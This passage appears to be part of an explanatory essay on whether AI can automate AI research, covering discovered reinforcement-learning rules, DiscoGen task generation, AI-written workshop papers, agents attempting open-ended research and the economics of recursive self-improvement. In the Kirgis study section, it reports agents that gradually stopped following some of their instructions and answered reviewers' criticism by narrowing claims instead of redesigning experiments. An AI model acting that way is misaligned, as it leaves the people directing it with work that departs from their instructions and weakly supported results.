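The system that found these algorithms adjusted a method that people had designed. Researchers at Google DeepMind had already gone further and let a search produce most of the learning rule (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, *Nature*).

A deep Q network learns by a human-written rule that sets a target for its estimate after each move. In the newer system, a second network, the meta-network, produces the agent's targets. The agent also makes predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, and the meta-network sets the targets for those as well. In the inner loop, agents play games and change their weights to match the targets. In the outer loop, the search changes the meta-network so that agents that learn from it earn more reward.

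According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, the resulting rule scored 13.86 on Atari games, where a human tester scores 1, and beat the rules people had designed. It also worked on sets of games the search hadn't used, including ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated.

This is the best evidence that a search can discover a better way to learn. The search had no fluid intelligence, so the result counts against the strict version of the charge that the argument for automated research is circular. Byrnes's objection to networks with fixed weights doesn't apply to the discovered rule, because the rule changes an agent's weights while the agent plays.

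The search improved the rule by which agents train, but it didn't aim to produce an agent that picks up a new game quickly. The agents weren't language models, and a game supplies a clear score at every stage. The search also has to test each rule by training agents with it, which is practical for a video game but very slow for a project that lasts months.

An earlier result offers some hope of avoiding this. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2020) searched for a learning rule using only toy environments. The search found its own alternative to value functions (estimates of future reward, like those in a deep Q network). Agents using the rule then learned to play Atari games reasonably well, though these were much more complex than the toy environments. If long-run adaptation works similarly, researchers could find a method using mostly short tests.

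### Does practice at research help with new research problems?

Companies might be able to improve automated researchers by giving them many research problems to practise on. Suitable problems used to be scarce because somebody had to write each one. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a generator that can produce about 100 billion problems by combining datasets with parts of a learning algorithm.

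For example, an agent might have to write the loss function for an image classifier. It can test its ideas on two sets of images, and the software then scores the finished function on a third set that the agent hasn't seen. This checks whether the agent's method works in general or only on the data it had.

DiscoBench is a fixed set of these tasks for testing. Goldie and colleagues tried three open models, which produced working code on 52% to 66% of attempts. None matched the standard human-designed algorithms overall. Many failures came from simple coding errors or from details that fitted only the practice data. When the models had to write every part of the algorithm, the success rate fell to between 18% and 41%.

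The researchers then tested whether experience of more tasks helped. They didn't train the research agent's weights. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2, using the agent's results as a guide. It always made 30 revisions, but these drew on one task, five, ten or 30. The table gives Elo ratings, which work as they do in chess, for algorithms that the agent wrote in new tasks:

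| Tasks used to revise the instructions | Familiar research areas | Unfamiliar research areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

More varied experience helped in areas that the revisions had covered, and helped much less in areas they hadn't. The 102-point lead in covered areas means winning about 64% of comparisons, while the 41-point lead in uncovered areas means winning about 56%. The error margins for the lowest and highest ratings in uncovered areas overlap, so the smaller gain could be partly luck.

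The instructions based on 30 tasks had more general principles of research than those based on one task, which contained a lot of advice about that task. This gives some support to the idea that varied practice produces general habits, but written advice can hold only a little of what a researcher learns. A better test would be to train the agent's weights on thousands of such tasks, which DiscoGen makes possible, though it would take far more computing power.

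### Choosing what to investigate

In all of these experiments, people had already decided what counted as an improvement. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, started with only a broad theme. It proposed ideas, ran experiments, wrote papers and reviewed them. Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, 2026). The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones.

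One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough that the organisers would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-written paper. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have produced about two acceptances. People also chose the most promising output at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, and reported that the system often produced naive ideas, faulty experiments and false citations.

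It's therefore fair to say that an AI system has written a publishable paper, but one acceptance at this level is weak evidence that the system can answer an important question. Peer review is also unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same conference papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

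Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning, and extra money for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

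The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments. This was better than expected, since nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about failures beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

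The agents started well, with ideas similar to the original authors' first attempts, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and gave them up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other dropped each of its six approaches within 14 hours and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no good method existed, although it still had about 110 hours before the original deadline.

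AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out the same serious problems that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. They also gradually stopped following some of their instructions, and both ended with more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated most of these mistakes on one of the questions. It found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had no money left for a proper test.

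These results warrant caution because the study covered only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had six days, much less than the original authors took, but they left so much of their budget unspent that more time probably wouldn't have helped. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company deliberately limits, and newer models may do better.

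Even so, the agents' mistakes seem to come from weak long-run adaptation. After a day of failed experiments, a good researcher would understand the problem better and design a stronger test. The agents had more results by then, but their choices didn't improve.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Companies report more automation than these case studies might suggest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

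If that 26% of the work took no time, research would run only about 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Claims about particular projects are also hard to check. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to train a smaller model and saving its researchers several weeks, but this contribution doesn't appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models.

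For fluid intelligence, a more useful question is whether the gains feed on themselves. Better models could find better algorithms, which would produce still better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power. It depends on the product of three quantities:

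- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1%, allowing for new ideas getting harder to find
- how much research effort effectively rises when models become 1% more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms become 1% more efficient

Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the product is above 1 and a smaller one if it's below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product would reach 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain is about 9%. If the other two quantities stay the same, the product is 9/15, or 0.6. An initial improvement would then lead to a second one 0.6 times as large as the first, a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on,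 for a total of 2.5 times the initial improvement. So AI could be speeding up research a lot without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

They call this a rough calculation. It relies on reports of engineers' productivity, which may be a poor measure of how fast a whole company makes discoveries. They also think the gain has been rising recently and could soon reach the threshold.

But passing the threshold wouldn't necessarily produce fluid intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might become extremely good at making training cheaper and at other work that a program can check, without getting any better at learning a new job over several months.

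The narrow loop could also stall. If AI can improve only one part of training, the other parts will eventually use most of the resources. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A lack of long-run adaptation could also hold the loop back, if better research requires AI systems that learn over the course of a project.

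### Did any of this produce long-run adaptation?

Most of these searches couldn't have found human-level fluid intelligence, because their scores didn't reward it. Xu and colleagues scored architectures and training algorithms on short questions. The tests of models whose weights GPT-6 Astra had edited also used standalone questions.

DiscoGen comes closer because one of its research areas is continual learning. An agent that did well in this area would have found a better way for a network to learn a series of tasks. That could be useful, but it wouldn't necessarily be cumulative learning, in which earlier tasks make later ones easier to learn.

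Some of the research systems built on their own discoveries. In the architecture search, 78% of the successful designs from the second half improved on designs from before round 900. But the language model hadn't become a better researcher by then. In each round it received a selection of stored designs and notes, and a fresh copy of the model could have taken over at any point with the same records. The system made progress because it used a score to decide which designs to keep.

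The agents in the case studies also kept records, but they had no such score and had to judge for themselves which results mattered. Kirgis and colleagues cite another experiment in which this went badly, even though the goal was clear. Researchers at Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complex board game and write down what they learned after each attempt. After 30 attempts, the models played no better than when they started.
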